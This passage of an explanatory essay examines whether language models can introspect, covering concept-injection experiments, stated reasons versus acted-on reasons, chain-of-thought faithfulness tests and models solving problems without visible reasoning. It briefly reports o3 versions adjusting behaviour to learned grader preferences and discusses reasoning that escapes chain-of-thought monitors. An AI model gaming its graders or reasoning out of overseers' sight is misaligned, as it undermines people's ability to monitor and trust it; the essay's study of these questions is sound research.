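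The researchers then taught each copy the preferences of new shoppers, one at a time, and measured which of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which for describing. In models built on the later copy, both tasks relied most on layer 38 of 64. In models built on the early copy, describing relied most on layer 38 but choosing relied most on layer 49. The accurate descriptions therefore seem to have relied partly on the same stored preferences as the choices. The overlap varied too much between models to show which individual ones are introspecting. Atkinson and colleagues note that an accurate model with little overlap might be a "correct confabulator".

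In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested models more directly by adding the pattern of activity for a concept to their processing and asking whether they noticed anything unusual. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, before writing anything that could have given it away. When the concept was text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 also described the thought as "overly intense", which Lindsey thinks may be embellishment.

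In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. But if the researchers had also inserted internal activity for "bread" earlier, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer about what it meant to say seems to depend partly on its earlier activity, not just on a guess at what sounds plausible. The experiment also shows that someone else can insert the intention the model reports.

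A model's denial isn't conclusive either. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model's most likely answer was that no concept had been inserted, even when one had been, but different prompts made it much better at telling the difference.

Comparisons between models also give conflicting results. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models could learn to predict their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could, which suggests they have some information about themselves that other models lack. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports a study in which a model's judgements about grammar matched its own word probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. The survey describes the evidence for such private access as mixed.

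### Stating a reason and acting on it

The rationale for a model's habit can remain free-floating even if the model can state it correctly. Someone who reads that people crave sugar because their ancestors needed the calories can then state a rationale for the craving, but craves sugar just as before. They are explaining their own behavior in the same way a biologist explains a cuckoo's.

A model may be able to state the rationale for a habit without acting on that rationale. Some inner state must produce the statement, but that state may affect only what the model says about the habit. The rationale is a represented reason for the habit only if the same state also helps produce the habit.

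People can also easily mistake a description of a habit for its rationale. "I prefer risk" describes what Betley and colleagues' models tended to do. The rationale is that risky choices matched the examples that training rewarded. A model could know that it prefers risk without representing anything about its training. Similarly, the later copy of Atkinson and colleagues' model seems to represent a reason for choosing a particular washing machine, such as its low noise, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the copy represents why it came to care about noise.

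Stating a reason is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to act on it. The late versions of o3 changed their behavior according to what they had learned about their graders' preferences, and that result would stand even if they had never mentioned a grader.

Written reasoning is a special case because the text itself can guide the answer. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answers changed. The size of the effect varied considerably from task to task. If altering the stated reason alters the answer, the model is acting on what it wrote, even if something it left out also influenced the answer. The text may merely accompany the answer, without affecting it, when such changes make no difference.

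If a model's stated reason does guide what it does, its habit has a new reason in addition to the old one. A model might first learn to check its sums because checking raised its score, and later check them because it has written that errors would mislead the user. The score still explains how the habit arose, but changing what the model concludes about the user could now change the habit.

### Answers without written reasoning

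Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that previously tested models could solve this way would take such a student about 6 minutes.

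OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to reason without writing out steps to the first stage of training, since models that predict text better are also better at it. If someone later asks such a model how it solved a problem, its reply has the same weakness as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the one. The reply may be true, but checking it requires evidence from inside the model or experiments on what changes its answer.
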